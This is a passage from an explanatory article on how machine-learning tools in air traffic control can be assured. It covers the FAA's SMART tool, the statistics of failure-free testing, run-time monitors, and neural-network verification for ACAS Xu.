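The FAA does not appear to have published a safety assessment of SMART, although Davis reports that officials mentioned making assessments. In October, lawmakers asked whether staff had completed and signed a safety risk management document and whether the FAA had formally decided to put the tool into service. When two dozen House Democrats wrote again in November, the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer them directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

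SMART is separate from controllers' systems, but that would justify a short assessment only if the tool had no effect on safety, and its forecasts can affect traffic and staffing. MeriTalk reports that Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, was not satisfied with the assurance that controllers' procedures were unchanged. He said that aviation unions were telling the committee the opposite. If the unions are right, the assessment has to cover more than the software.

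Federal policy may require further evidence. A memorandum from the White House budget office classifies AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before using them, get an independent review of the impact assessment, and train the operators. An agency can decide in writing that a system falls outside the category, or waive a requirement. Lawmakers asked which of these steps the FAA had taken for SMART.

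House Democrats requested an audit covering how the FAA evaluates the AI in SMART and whether it has set measurable reliability standards, MeriTalk reports. The request had no deadline. Publishing the list of hazards, the forecast errors on stormy days and the plan for an outage would answer most of these questions much sooner.

### How long a test would have to run

Nobody can establish the lowest failure rates just by running a system and waiting. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

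e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in ten million hours, testers must run it without failure for long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. For failure rate λ and test length T, setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so T is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years for one system.

| Running time without a failure | Failure rate it supports with 95% confidence |
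|---|---|
| 50 days, one system | Below one in 400 hours |
| 1 year, one system | Below one in 2,900 hours |
| 10 years, 100 systems | Below one in 2.9 million hours |
| 3,400 years, one system | Below one in 10 million hours |

Even at a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, 100 centres running the software day and night would together have one about every 11 years, so the target isn't excessive. A planning tool can be much less reliable, but 50 days without trouble, the length of SMART's trial around Washington, would be weak evidence against even monthly failures.

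One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Correcting the fault creates new software, so strictly the count starts again. Retraining a model also restarts the count, so a model retrained every year never builds up a long record.

Simulation can provide the hours. At 50 times real speed, the Bluebird twin would need 68 years to simulate 3,400 years, and a thousand computers running at that speed could do it in 25 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If a radar fault that always defeats the software occurs once in a million hours, the true failure rate is at least ten times the limit, but a simulator that leaves out the fault will never reveal it. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for showing that none remain, because testers can concentrate on storms, slow crews and faulty data instead of waiting for them.

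### Independent monitors

Another approach, called run-time assurance, is to have a simpler system catch the learned software's mistakes. For example, before routing software sends a clearance, a monitor could run a lost-radio check like Mallard's. If the clearance failed the check, the monitor would block it and either leave the aircraft at its present level or choose another safe level.

Suppose the software proposes a dangerous clearance once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous clearance in 10,000. Together they let one through every ten million hours. To support the first figure, testers need about 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal, or 125 days of continuous running. The second is harder to support, because the monitor has to catch about 30,000 dangerous clearances in a row. The software would take 30 million hours to produce that many, so testers have to create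 them themselves. If the monitor is made of fixed rules, reviewers can also trace its code in the ordinary way.

Multiplying the two rates works only if the two programs fail independently, which the two copies of FPRSA-R did not. Even if only one dangerous clearance in 100 comes from wrong data that both programs share, one gets past the monitor every 100,000 hours, a hundred times too often. The monitor also needs a safe alternative to impose, and there may not be one a few seconds before two aircraft lose separation.

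### Proofs about neural networks

A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known proofs in aviation concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones from the family meant to succeed TCAS. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers compressed an early version of this table into 45 small neural networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then wrote a program, *Reluplex*, to prove facts about the networks.

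Each unit in these networks passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. A miniature network shows how this helps. Take an input x between 0 and 3, and let the output be

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking two cases that together cover every x. If x is below 1, the second term is zero and the output is x. If x is 1 or more, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

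Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which could in principle produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved, for example, that most of the networks never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. It also found an input for which one network violated a requirement.

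Later programs are much faster, and their developers compare them in a yearly competition. More importantly, researchers began to study whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the situation for the next one. Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the early compressed networks, which had passed most tests of single decisions, and found encounters that ended in a collision. These collisions occurred even though the study assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once and an intruder that flew straight.

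ACAS Xu was also unusually well suited to proof, because its networks have only a few inputs and the original table specifies what they should do. Developers usually turn to machine learning because nobody can write such a specification. A proof could show that a climb-rate model never predicts an impossible rate, or that a slight change in temperature never changes the prediction by more than 100 feet a minute. It could not show that the prediction is within 300 feet a minute of the aircraft's actual rate, because that also depends on the crew and the weather. For air traffic control, proof therefore looks most useful for the monitor, whose job can be defined exactly.

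### Too slow or too permissive

The approval process is slow. The SAE and EUROCAE committee needed seven years to get close to a first standard, and that standard leaves out the most ambitious systems. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until about 2050. He advises training schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. If those dates hold, software that contains machine learning and shares a sector with a controller is at least eight years away.

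Delaying approval costs money, and it also reduces safety if the tool would have prevented accidents. Finding out whether it would have requires evidence, which can be collected before the rules are final. A centre can run a machine-learning alert on live traffic without showing its warnings to controllers, then compare it with the existing alert. Five years of such records would strengthen an application for approval much more than a request for lighter rules would.

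By contrast, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. It also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions.

The first demand would rule out everything from EASA's Level 2B upwards, including the planned arrangement at Maastricht where software handles its own flights. This seems too broad, because Eurocontrol's slot program already issues departure times by itself. The second demand is more persuasive for decisions that nobody has time to check. For a predicted climb rate, which can be checked against radar within minutes, a good record of errors is probably more useful than an explanation of the network.

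The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. EASA says that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and for now it limits how critical a learned system may be. However, its draft third issue reportedly proposes relaxing the assurance level by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall. This would be difficult to reconcile with the pilots' demand, because a developer would be asking to provide weaker evidence on the basis of a safety benefit that the evidence is supposed to establish.
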